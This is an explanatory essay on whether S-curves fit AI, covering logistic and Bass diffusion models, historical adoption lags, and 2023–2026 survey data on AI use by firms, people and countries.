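# S-curves and artificial intelligence: diffusion, plateaus, sudden jumps and what they imply for forecasting its impact

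## What an S-curve claims, and about which quantity

An S-curve rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off toward a ceiling. The total number of people who have caught a disease often follows this path during an epidemic, with few new cases at first, then many, then few again. Sociologists and economists have long used S-curves to describe how new technologies spread among farmers, households and firms. Engineers instead use them to describe how a technology's performance improves until it nears a physical or practical limit. People now apply S-curves to artificial intelligence (AI) in both ways, and those who follow the field disagree about whether either fits.

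Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue one side of the debate in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They class AI as a general-purpose technology, the kind that finds uses in nearly every industry, alongside electricity, the car and the internet. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes their case as an argument from precedent. Earlier technologies also brought bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and a dangerous early period before regulators caught up. An S-curve is the natural way to draw this view. Electricity spread slowly at first, then fast, and in rich countries stopped spreading once nearly every home and factory had it.

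The other side expects a sudden jump or runaway progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, and the better systems then do that research faster. The history of electricity has no equivalent. Thompson makes a similar point about cars, which changed the world but never turned themselves into more advanced machines.

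### Adoption, capability and impact

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people found it disappointing, and some of them moved toward the view that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that these new sympathisers had probably misunderstood the thesis. They expect AI's impacts to be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Their argument doesn't assume that capabilities will plateau, so they say a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against it.

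Someone who says that AI will level off may mean its adoption, its capability or its impact. Adoption is the number or share of people, firms or countries that use the technology, and diffusion is the process by which adoption grows. Capability is what the best available AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Impact is the change in output, jobs, safety or power that follows. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A developer builds a new language model, someone uses the model to build a better legal research tool, and someone then has to persuade law firms to use it. Capability rises with the first step, before any law firm has adopted the tool. Impact may take longer still, because a firm can buy the tool and go on staffing and billing its cases as before. Narayanan's slides for his talk *AI as Normal Technology* separate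 early adoption from adaptation, the stage at which people and organisations change what they do because the technology exists.

Forecasters have found some links in this chain harder to predict than others. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, published an essay in 2021 predicting what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that his predictions about the technology were eerily accurate, but that his predictions about its social effects were, overall, wrong even in direction. They report that he conceded as much. This is one forecaster's record, as described by his opponents, but it shows how a person can be right about capability and wrong about impact.

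Claims about limits also need to be sorted by the quantity they describe. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that Stanford's hundred-year study of AI concluded that scaling (training ever larger models on more data and computing power) is hitting limits, and that AI "is not yet paying its way". The first conclusion is about capability and the second is about impact, so either could be true without the other.

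The two camps still disagree once their claims are sorted by quantity. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject a sudden take-off in capability, and they think AI researchers are nowhere close to building systems that improve themselves. More important for their thesis, they hold that self-improvement would not change the outcome much, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI, for instance in regulation or in institutions that reform slowly, and better technical design cannot remove them. They admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrives. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. That estimate is about capability, and the two camps disagree most about how strongly such a capability would drive adoption and impact.

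### The logistic curve

The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised in the 1830s to describe a population that runs up against the limits of its resources:

y(t) = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

Here y(t) is the quantity at time t, and exp is the exponential function, which raises the number 2.718 to the power in the brackets. K is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but does not pass. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is. The midpoint t0 is the date when the quantity reaches half of K.

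Suppose that 80% of the firms in a country will eventually use a new tool, that r is 1 per year, and that the midpoint falls in year 5. The table compares the resulting curve with an exponential curve that has the same starting value and r but no ceiling.

| Year | Firms using the tool (%) | Gain over the year (points) | Exponential curve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
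| 2 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 5.7 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 21.5 | 12.0 | 29.2 |
| 5 | 40.0 | 18.5 | 79.5 |
| 6 | 58.5 | 18.5 | over 100 |
| 7 | 70.5 | 12.0 | over 100 |
| 8 | 76.2 | 5.7 | over 100 |

For the first two or three years, the error in an ordinary survey would hide the difference between the curves. By year 5 the exponential curve is at twice the true figure, and by year 6 it has passed 100%, which is impossible for a share.

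This follows from the growth equation behind the formula, in which the quantity grows at the rate r × y × (1 − y/K). While y is small, the bracket is close to 1, so growth is roughly proportional to y, or exponential. As y approaches K, the bracket shrinks toward zero. The product is largest when y is half of K, so the inflection point, where growth per year peaks and starts to fall, is at half the ceiling, or 40% of firms in the example. The percentage growth rate, however, falls from the start. The halfway rule is specific to the logistic curve. The Gompertz curve, another S-shaped formula, has its inflection point at about 37% of the ceiling.

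Anyone who knew the inflection point of a logistic curve could therefore find the ceiling by doubling the value there. Before the inflection point, however, the data contain very little information about the ceiling. Suppose the same numbers are points on an index with no natural maximum. If the ceiling rises from 80 to 800 and the midpoint moves from year 5 to year 7.3, the values for the first three dates become 0.54, 1.47 and 3.97, compared with 0.54, 1.44 and 3.79 before. A tenfold increase in the ceiling changes the third value by less than 5%. The research organisation METR, which tracks AI progress on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own data, because small differences in the data would produce wildly different ceilings. Other analysts have fitted logistic curves to AI data, but the inflection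 points they obtain are disputed.

### Plateaus and discontinuities

A plateau is a long period in which a quantity hardly rises. A discontinuity is a jump that equals many years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, a quantity that had doubled every year and then grew a thousandfold in one year would have made about ten years' progress in that year. The comparison has to be with the trend before the jump, because otherwise the steep middle of any S-curve would count as a discontinuity. In the table, the gain in year 5 is about twenty times the gain in year 1, although both come from the same smooth formula.

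The same quantity can jump and plateau, in either order, although people often treat the two as rival predictions. For example, it can make a decade's worth of progress in one jump and then stay at that level for a generation.

A ceiling on capability need not be near human ability. In chess, the best programs no longer lose to people, and they draw with one another so often from the ordinary starting position that organisers of computer tournaments have them start from unbalanced ones. Any remaining room for improvement is far above the level of the best human player. Ruling out a discontinuity also doesn't determine how high the curve will go. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Naam doubts that AI research will become a runaway process but still expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology. Noah Smith, who published the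 essay on his blog, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion and thinks the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" with or without one.

### The usual measures

Researchers usually measure adoption as the share of firms or people who use AI, which they obtain from surveys. That share depends on what counts as use. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish access to a product from diffusion, and insist on asking how many people use it, for how long and for what. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, a count that included the transcription of dictated notes.

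One of several measures of capability is a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems. The score is usually the share of problems the model solves. Because it cannot exceed 100%, it flattens once models solve nearly every problem, even if they continue to improve.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR times human experts on its tasks, has the AI system attempt the same tasks, fits a logistic curve to the chance of success as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses the stated rate. This curve slopes downward with task length and does not forecast progress over time. A two-hour horizon means that the system succeeds at the stated rate on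 tasks that take a skilled human two hours, not that it can work unattended for two hours. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR treats values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and in a note on the measure's limits METR (2026) warns that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that horizons from test suites greatly overstate the length of task that AI manages in actual research at AI companies.

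The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Because many models have been tested on several of the benchmarks, Epoch can estimate how hard each benchmark is relative to the others, and a model scores higher by doing well on the harder ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the scale is arbitrary, so the 15% higher score does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

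A percentage of firms has a natural zero and maximum, but capability has no agreed unit, and the shape of a curve depends on the unit. A time horizon that doubles every six months is an exponential curve when plotted in minutes and a straight line when plotted in doublings. If one plots the logarithm of the shares in the table above, the S disappears and the line bends downward from the start. Anyone who reports that capability is speeding up or levelling off therefore has to name the measure, and even then the trend may reflect only that measure.

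### What decides the matter

Whether an S-curve is useful for predicting the future of AI depends on four questions, and the first is which quantity the curve describes. A fall in the number of firms adopting AI each year is not evidence that the systems have stopped improving, and a record benchmark score is not evidence that any office works differently.

What sets the ceiling of an S-curve depends on the quantity it describes. In an epidemic, the ceiling is the number of people who can catch the disease. For the adoption of AI, it is presumably the number of firms and people with a use for it that is worth the price. For capability, the limit might lie in the machine, because data or computing power is short, or in the task. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for a limit in the task when they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of human forecasters on geopolitical events.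 They think such teams already come close to the error that no amount of computation can remove. In chess, by contrast, more computation keeps improving play far beyond the human level. For impact, Narayanan and Kapoor look to limits outside the technology.

Forecasters also need to know how high the ceiling is and when growth will approach it. In the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander agrees that every exponential trend must eventually turn into an S-curve, also called a sigmoid. But he argues that this doesn't tell anyone when the turn will come, or whether it will come before AI reaches a level that matters.

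Finally, an S-curve can mislead if the technology itself changes. Alexander's example is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine. Each generation improved until it neared its limit and a better one replaced it, and the last stopped at about 3,500 km/h. An observer who fitted an S-curve to propeller aircraft would have correctly predicted the propeller's limit but missed the higher speeds that later engines reached. Forecasts of adoption have a similar problem, because the basic models of diffusion, such as the one Frank Bass published in 1969, treat the product as fixed while buyers take it up. AI developers replace their models every few months, and as Narayanan and Kapoor observe, a new capability reaches users as soon as it is released. A firm that tried a chatbot in 2023 and found no use for it faces a different product in 2026, so the number of firms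 with a use for AI, which is the ceiling on adoption, may have changed.

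## How adoption comes to follow an S-curve

The logistic formula describes an S-curve but doesn't explain why adoption follows one. A theory of diffusion has to show how thousands of separate decisions, such as farmers' decisions to buy tractors, add up to that curve.

Much of the theory grew out of research on corn seed. In the 1930s, farmers in the American Midwest began to plant hybrid corn, which yields more than the older open-pollinated varieties but requires farmers to buy new seed every year. The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross studied its spread in Iowa and reported in 1943 that adoption had taken more than ten years and that most farmers had at first planted hybrids on only a fraction of their land. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the share of corn land planted with hybrids in each state and crop-reporting district. In a later article in *Science*,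 Griliches (1960) reported that adoption followed an S-shaped path almost everywhere, growing fastest near the midpoint, and that farmers' use of combines, corn pickers and balers followed the same pattern.

### Contagion

One explanation is that a new technology spreads like an infection. The sociologist Everett Rogers, whose 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations* drew on more than 500 studies, described diffusion as a process of communication. A few adventurous people try the technology first, others hear about it from them or see how it works out for them, and the most cautious wait until nearly everyone they know has it.

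When a technology spreads by word of mouth, adoption follows an S-curve because a conversation can produce a new user only if one person uses the technology and the other doesn't. If people meet at random, the number of such conversations is proportional to F × (1 − F), where F is the share who have adopted. That product is about 0.01 when 1% have adopted, 0.25 when half have, and 0.01 again at 99%. Growth is therefore slow at both ends and fastest in the middle, as in the logistic curve.

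Firms also copy one another. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, tested a model of this kind on twelve innovations in the coal, steel, brewing and railroad industries. Most of them required expensive new equipment. In his model, a firm becomes more likely to adopt an innovation as more of its competitors do, because their experience reduces the risk. He found that imitation was faster when the innovation was more profitable and when it required a smaller investment.

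Contagion is most convincing as an explanation of adoption when people lack information that only users can supply. It is less convincing when everyone has already heard of the product, although they may still not know how to use it profitably.

### Differing thresholds

An S-curve can also arise when everyone is fully informed and nobody copies anyone else. In what economists call the probit model, the benefit differs from firm to firm, the cost falls over time, and each firm buys once its benefit exceeds the cost.

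Suppose a machine is worth $100,000 to the average firm, and its worth to individual firms follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20,000. The price starts at $150,000 and falls by $10,000 a year. At first, fewer than 1% of firms would gain from buying. Adoption rises by less than 2 percentage points in the first year and by 19 points in the fifth, when the price reaches $100,000 and half of all firms have bought. In the ninth year it rises by only 4 points, because few firms remain. Adoption follows an S-curve because the machine's worth to most firms is close to the average, so a steadily falling price makes buying worthwhile for most of them in the middle years. If the benefits were spread evenly instead, adoption would rise in a straight line. If the price stopped falling at $80,000, adoption would stop at 84%, because the machine would be worth less than its price to the remaining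 firms.

The economic historian Paul David used this reasoning to explain the spread of the mechanical reaper in the nineteenth-century Midwest, where the machine was profitable only on farms above a certain size. He assumed that farmers had full information and maximised profit, deliberately departing from earlier researchers, who had blamed slow adoption on ignorance.

Griliches's results for corn also suggest that profit influenced adoption. He summarized the differences between areas with three numbers: the date when adoption got going, the slope of the curve, and its ceiling. He attributed late starts partly to the supply of seed, because breeders had to develop hybrids suited to each area and seed companies entered the more profitable markets first. He attributed the differences in slope and ceiling at least partly to how much farmers gained by switching. In *Hybrid Corn Revisited*,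 Dixon (1980) reassessed the role of profitability with later data and other measures of the speed of diffusion. Griliches's evidence is consistent with the threshold explanation, but he observed areas rather than individual farmers, and higher profits could also have made news of the hybrids spread faster.

### Replacement of an old technology

In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry, who worked at General Electric, proposed a model for cases in which a new product does an old product's job, as synthetic fibres did for natural ones. They assumed that the percentage growth of the new product's market share is proportional to the share the old product still holds. With f for the new share, this gives

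f / (1 − f) = exp(r(t − t0))

which is the logistic curve again, with a ceiling of 100%. The left side is the ratio of new to old. Its logarithm rises in a straight line, so a forecaster can draw the line through the early data and extend it. If r is 0.3 per year, the new product takes about 15 years to go from 10% of the market to 90%. Fisher and Pry reported good fits for 17 substitutions.

They also assumed that a substitution that has reached a few percent of the market will run to completion. This fixes the ceiling in advance, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate it, which is the hardest part of the problem. The assumption makes sense for two fibres that serve the same purpose, but for a technology that takes over some parts of a job and leaves others to people, someone first has to decide what the whole market is.

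### What a good fit can and cannot show

The economist Paul Geroski, in his survey *Models of Technology Diffusion*, writes that there are "many ways to generate an S-curve". He adds a model from population ecology, in which the first firms to use a technology make it respectable and later ones compete for limited room. An S-shaped adoption curve is therefore weak evidence for any one of these mechanisms.

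The mechanism behind adoption still matters for forecasting. In the threshold example, a sudden price cut from $150,000 to $80,000 would lead more than four-fifths of all firms to adopt at once. Under pure contagion, the same cut would affect adoption only as word spread among firms. A forecaster who has fitted a smooth curve to past adoption may miss a sudden jump caused by a price cut.

### The Bass equation

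In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass combined contagion with a second source of sales. Let F be the share of eventual buyers who have already bought. Bass assumed that those who have not yet bought do so at a rate p + qF. The coefficient p stands for influences from outside, such as advertising, and works from the first day. The coefficient q measures the influence of earlier buyers, which grows as their number grows. Multiplying this rate by the share of people still to buy gives the growth of F:

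dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

If p is zero, the equation becomes the logistic equation with growth rate q, but adoption can't start by itself because a product with no users has nobody to spread it. If q is zero, adoption doesn't follow an S-curve, because sales are highest at launch and shrink as fewer potential buyers remain.

Multiplying out the right side gives p + (q − p)F − qF², a parabola in F. As long as q is larger than p, its highest point is at

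F* = (q − p) / 2q

which is below one half, and close to it only when q is many times larger than p. Solving the equation with F = 0 at launch gives

F(t) = (1 − exp(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) exp(−(p + q)t))

and F reaches its peak-sales value at

t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

Textbooks usually give 0.03 for the average p and 0.38 for the average q, with time in years. With these values, sales peak after ln(12.67)/0.41, or about 6.2 years, when 46% of eventual buyers have bought. The table keeps p at 0.03 and varies q.

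| q | Years to peak sales | Share adopted at the peak (%) | Growth at the peak (points per year) | Share adopted after 10 years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at launch | 0 | 3.0 | 26 |
| 0.20 | 8.2 | 42.5 | 6.6 | 54 |
| 0.30 | 7.0 | 45.0 | 9.1 | 70 |
| 0.38 | 6.2 | 46.1 | 11.1 | 81 |
| 0.50 | 5.3 | 47.0 | 14.0 | 92 |

Stronger imitation makes the curve steeper and the peak earlier, but it hardly changes the share adopted at the peak. The timing also depends on p. If p falls to 0.01, at the lower end of the usual range, and q stays at 0.38, the peak comes later, at 9.3 years.

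The model fitted sales of almost every product Bass and his successors tried, despite large differences in pricing and advertising. But most of these fits describe products whose history was already known, and a curve with three numbers chosen for each product (p, q and the size of the market) can match most histories that rise and then slow down. Forecasting partway through a product's adoption is harder. According to *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of unreviewed marketing notes, fits of static models such as Bass's tend to underestimate the size of the market and overestimate the strength of imitation.

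### Two centuries of adoption lags

A product can become widely used in one country decades before it reaches another. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) uses data on 15 technologies in 166 countries to estimate an average adoption lag of 45 years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country.

Comin and Hobijn had no record of when most countries first used a technology, so they inferred the date from the bend in the curve of its use. In their model, growth in the use of a technology slows the longer a country has had it, so a country whose curve is still steep must have started late. In a 2008 draft, they date the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method gave plausible and precise dates for 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data,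 and the draft's results are based only on those. They found that steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, a technology invented ten years later than another was adopted 4.3 years faster, an acceleration that began long before digital technology.

In an earlier paper, Comin and Hobijn found that the most important influences on how quickly a country adopts a technology were its education and skills, type of government, openness to trade and adoption of predecessor technologies. The last of these suggests that countries build on earlier technologies when they adopt new ones.

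Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separately estimated when 25 technologies arrived in 139 countries and how intensively they were used. The average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 42 years. Averages for individual technologies ranged from 130 years for mechanised cotton spindles to 6 for the internet, with electricity at 47. The lag was about 0.8% shorter in Western countries and about 1.1% shorter elsewhere for each year later that a technology was invented, so poorer countries were catching up in how soon they got new technologies.

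Non-Western countries were falling behind in how intensively they used new technologies. Once a technology had arrived, and after allowing for differences in income, they used it on average at 47% of the Western level. The gap was wider for newer technologies, though the trend is uneven. In the average country of the sample, intensity was about 83% of the Western level for spindles, 27% for cars and 47% for the internet. A country may therefore have an early adoption date for a technology that most of its firms barely use.

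In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 update for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the method to 31 technologies. They found an average lag of 41 years, but only 7 years for third-generation mobile networks and 2 for fourth-generation ones. They also found that developing countries used fourth-generation networks at 135% of the intensity of advanced economies, which they take as evidence of leapfrogging. But their figures for mobile networks count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone that can receive it, so the figures measure network coverage and provide little information about use.

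Their figures for green technology show how much a lag depends on the choice of starting date. Electric cars have an average lag of 37 years, counted from a General Motors prototype of 1973, and solar power has one of 56 years, counted from the silicon cell of 1954. A comparable figure for AI would depend largely on whether the count began with the first neural networks in the 1950s or the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

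### Where the models' assumptions fail

The simple models of diffusion share five assumptions, and a technology that improves every month strains all of them.

- The technology stays the same. Bass's p and q, like the benefits in the threshold example, keep their values from launch to saturation, even if the product improves in the meantime.
- The population of possible adopters is fixed, and nobody leaves. Bass modelled first purchases of durable goods such as clothes dryers. His F can't fall, whereas a firm can cancel an AI subscription after a month.
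- The forecaster knows the ceiling, or can at least treat it as constant. Better performance or a lower price can raise it.
- Adoption is a yes-or-no event. A lawyer who asks a chatbot one question a month and a firm that sends it every contract both count as one adopter.
- The adopters are people or firms who decide for themselves. A software company can add an AI feature to a program that millions of people already use, and one program can call on an AI system with no person choosing it at that moment.

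The yes-or-no assumption already failed for older technologies. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that a technology did not "diffuse in a logistic way" once they counted how intensively adopters used it. The share of households with electricity cannot exceed 100%, but the electricity each household uses can keep rising as people buy more appliances. In their survey *Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Mestieri consider country-level yes-or-no measures most useful for the period up to about 1900. The number of AI users could therefore follow an S-curve while the amount of work they give it follows a quite different curve.

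Looking back on his corn research, Griliches acknowledged that time in his logistic curve was "essentially exogenous". In the formula, adoption rises as time passes, and no variable represents a better seed or a lower price.

One remedy is to let the ceiling K in the logistic growth equation grow at a steady rate g, smaller than the adopters' own growth rate r. After the early years, the number of adopters settles at a fraction 1 − g/r of the ceiling and grows at the same rate as the ceiling. If r is 100% and g is 20% per year, adoption stays at about 80% of the rising ceiling. Adoption does not level off until the ceiling stops rising. A share of firms must level off eventually because it cannot exceed 100%, but the number of tasks for which people use a technology has no such obvious limit.

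Rapid improvement can also slow adoption. A factory owner who expects a much better machine next year has a reason to put off buying this year's. Customers have less reason to delay when they rent a service by the month and it improves while they use it, though a firm that must retrain its staff for each version may still prefer to wait.

### Successive generations

John Norton and Frank Bass extended the Bass equation in 1987 to products that come in generations, such as memory chips. Each generation has its own Bass curve, starting at its launch. It attracts customers who had not bought any earlier version and also draws users from the earlier generation. Use of each generation rises and then falls, while total use can keep growing. In the data researchers have examined, p and q were generally about the same from one generation to the next.

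Suppose that the first version of a tool is useful to 20% of firms, that a second is useful to another 30%, and that both spread with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. If the second version comes out in year 5, total adoption reaches 26% of firms in year 10 and 44% in year 15, with no plateau at 20%. If the second version comes out in year 15 instead, adoption is at 19% that year and growing by less than a quarter of a percentage point per year. An analyst would have good reason to call the market saturated at that point, even though 44% of firms would be using the tool ten years later.

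A plateau in adoption can therefore be a pause between generations of a technology, and forecasters cannot predict this from the early part of the curve. The Norton–Bass model does not solve this problem, because the forecaster has to supply the launch date of the next generation and the number of new customers it will attract. Both depend on engineering progress, which the model does not include. AI generations are also harder to separate, since developers alter their systems between major releases and customers may use several versions at once.

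### The technologies that never spread

Almost all this evidence comes from technologies that succeeded. Rogers warned of a pro-innovation bias in his field. Researchers tended to assume that an innovation ought to spread, and to study the ones that had. His own book includes a counterexample from the Peruvian village of Los Molinos, where health workers campaigned for two years to persuade people to boil their drinking water. Villagers associated boiled water with illness, and the campaign largely failed.

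Failed technologies tend to drop out of collections of S-curves because nobody can estimate the midpoint of an adoption curve that never rose. The cross-country studies have the same problem. Comin and Mestieri began with a database of 104 technologies and kept 25 major ones with data from many rich and poor countries. A technology that had failed in most of the world would probably not have qualified. They state that they assume the 25 represent all technologies of the period. Within the sample, countries that adopted late are more likely to lack usable data, and Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that this probably makes their estimated lags for poor countries too short.

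The same selection can happen within a single technology. Several versions of a technology often compete before it spreads. In one class of models that Geroski reviews, buyers copy one another once one version wins. A chart of the winning version's adoption begins with its rise and omits the versions that people tried and abandoned.

This undermines forecasts based on Fisher and Pry's rule that a new product with a few percent of the market will go on to take all of it. Researchers based that rule on substitutions that had gone far enough to attract their attention. To know how often an early rise leads to wide adoption, they would need a sample of technologies chosen before anyone knew which would succeed, and the classic collections of diffusion curves were not assembled that way.

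## AI's adoption measured against the curve

### The share of American firms

The U.S. Census Bureau keeps the longest official record of AI use by firms. It surveys 1.2 million American businesses in rotation and publishes new results every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms reported using AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services", and by September 2025 about 10% did. In November 2025 the bureau began asking instead about AI use "in any of its business functions", and 17.3% of firms said yes. By early October 2026 the share had reached 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Census releases by the consultancy Kent Applied.

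Much of the jump in reported AI use in late 2025 came from a change in the wording of the survey question. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculated for the Federal Reserve that reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing between the old series and the new. A factory that used AI only to draft advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

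The old series also produced a false alarm, or at least a premature one. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census figures in which adoption by large firms seemed to have peaked and begun to fall. The bureau stopped asking the old question, so nobody knows whether that series would have recovered. But the programmer Simon Willison redrew the chart a year later, using the broader question, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). He found that use among firms with at least 250 employees had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

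The bureau used the broader question for less than a year. In October 2026, after an executive order renamed the technology, it began asking firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Confused respondents or ordinary survey error could easily explain the fall in yes answers.

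### Two points and three ceilings

The eleven months with constant wording are enough for a worked example. The share of firms using AI was 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026, 0.88 years later. Rearranging the logistic formula gives

ln(y / (K − y)) = r(t − t0)

If every firm will eventually use AI, K is 100. The left side is then ln(17.3/82.7), or −1.56, at the first date and ln(24.6/75.4), or −1.12, at the second. It rises by 0.44 in 0.88 years, so r is 0.50 per year. The curve reaches its midpoint when the left side is zero, which happens 1.12/0.50, or 2.2, years after the second date, at the end of 2028. The table repeats the calculation for lower ceilings and extends each curve.

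| Assumed ceiling (%) | r per year | Midpoint | Share in October 2027 (%) | Share in October 2028 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | December 2028 | 35 | 47 |
| 60 | 0.61 | May 2027 | 34 | 42 |
| 40 | 0.84 | March 2026 | 31 | 36 |

Depending on the assumed ceiling, the fastest growth is either more than two years away or already over. The two data points can't show which ceiling is right, because for any ceiling above 24.6%, the formula's other two unknowns, r and t0, can be set so that the curve passes exactly through both points. The dates are also sensitive to the data used. With the rounded figures in circulation in the summer of 2026, 18% for November and 22% for July, the midpoints fall at the end of 2029, in autumn 2027 and in spring 2026. Slightly different starting figures and three more months of data moved the first of these dates by a year.

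Waiting for more data will only slowly make it easier to tell the three curves apart. In October 2027 they would still lie within four percentage points of one another, and results can differ by more than a point from one survey to the next. For example, the share fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between late January and early February 2026.

The surveys between the two end points add a little information. Adoption rose by 2.5 percentage points in the five months to mid-April 2026 and by 4.8 points in the next five and a half months. A curve with a 40% ceiling would give gains of 3.5 and 3.8 points, so the surveys are mild evidence against that ceiling, the lowest of those considered. But growth also sped up more than it would on the curve with a 100% ceiling (3.3 points, then 4.0), so either the surveys were noisy or something the formula leaves out changed, such as the product.

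### People and countries

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey American adults instead of firms. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reported that 45% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) put the share at 54.6%, a rise of 10 points in twelve months. Counting from the first mass-market product in each case, the economists found that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer, and overall faster than either the computer or the internet. According to an Anthropic report summarised by Dataconomy (2025), the internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption that generative AI reached in two.

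The comparison favors AI somewhat, because a family in 1981 had to buy a computer, whereas in 2022 anyone with a browser could use ChatGPT for free. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopt a technology sooner when they already have its predecessors, and billions of people had already bought the equipment needed to use AI when it arrived. Its fast start is therefore weak evidence of where adoption will stop.

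OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 400 million in February 2025, 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million by February 2026. Growth was slower in the last four months than in the previous eight, in both absolute and percentage terms, as it would be past an inflection point. But four months is a short time, and people can also move to a competitor's chatbot.

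Microsoft estimates, by country, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during a quarter. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). *KI-Boom hält an, Österreich liegt weit über dem Schnitt* (2026), in the Austrian newspaper Heute, reports that the world figure rose from 17.8% to 18.8% in the next quarter and the Emirates' figure rose to 73.3%. If the estimates are right, adoption grew by about three points in one quarter in a country where more than two-thirds of working-age people already used AI. That makes a ceiling near 50% look unlikely for countries with similar incomes and internet access.

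The estimates may be inaccurate. They rely mainly on data from Windows computers and Microsoft's products, and only partly cover Apple devices, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). They put US adoption at 31.3% in early 2026, far below the 54.6% that Bick and his colleagues had found in a survey months earlier.

Microsoft also found that the gap in adoption between rich and developing countries had widened by 1.5 points since late 2025, to 27.5% against 15.4%. The gap would also widen if both groups were on the same S-curve with developing countries a few years behind, until the rich countries passed the steep part. The gap in how intensively countries use AI may last longer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. In September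 2025 the result was 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Four months later Anthropic reported that use per person was converging among American states fast enough to equalise in two to five years, but still rose with income across countries. Comin and Mestieri found the same pattern in older technologies, which reached poor countries with shorter and shorter delays but remained little used there.

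### From having tried AI to relying on it

Surveys taken in the United States within a few months of one another can produce very different rates of AI adoption. The second figure below comes from a Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), and the others come from Allen's comparison.

| What the survey counted, November 2025 to January 2026 | Share (%) |
|---|---|
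| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18 |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | 32 |
| Workers who used generative AI for work | 41 |
| Workers who used it for work every day in the previous week | 12 |
| Workers whose firm has adopted AI, according to its executives | 78 |

Allen attributes most of the spread among the adoption figures to differences in the unit they count. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of the workforce and use AI the most. The last of the adoption figures describes access to AI more than use of it, because all 50,000 employees of a bank would count even if only its fraud department had adopted AI.

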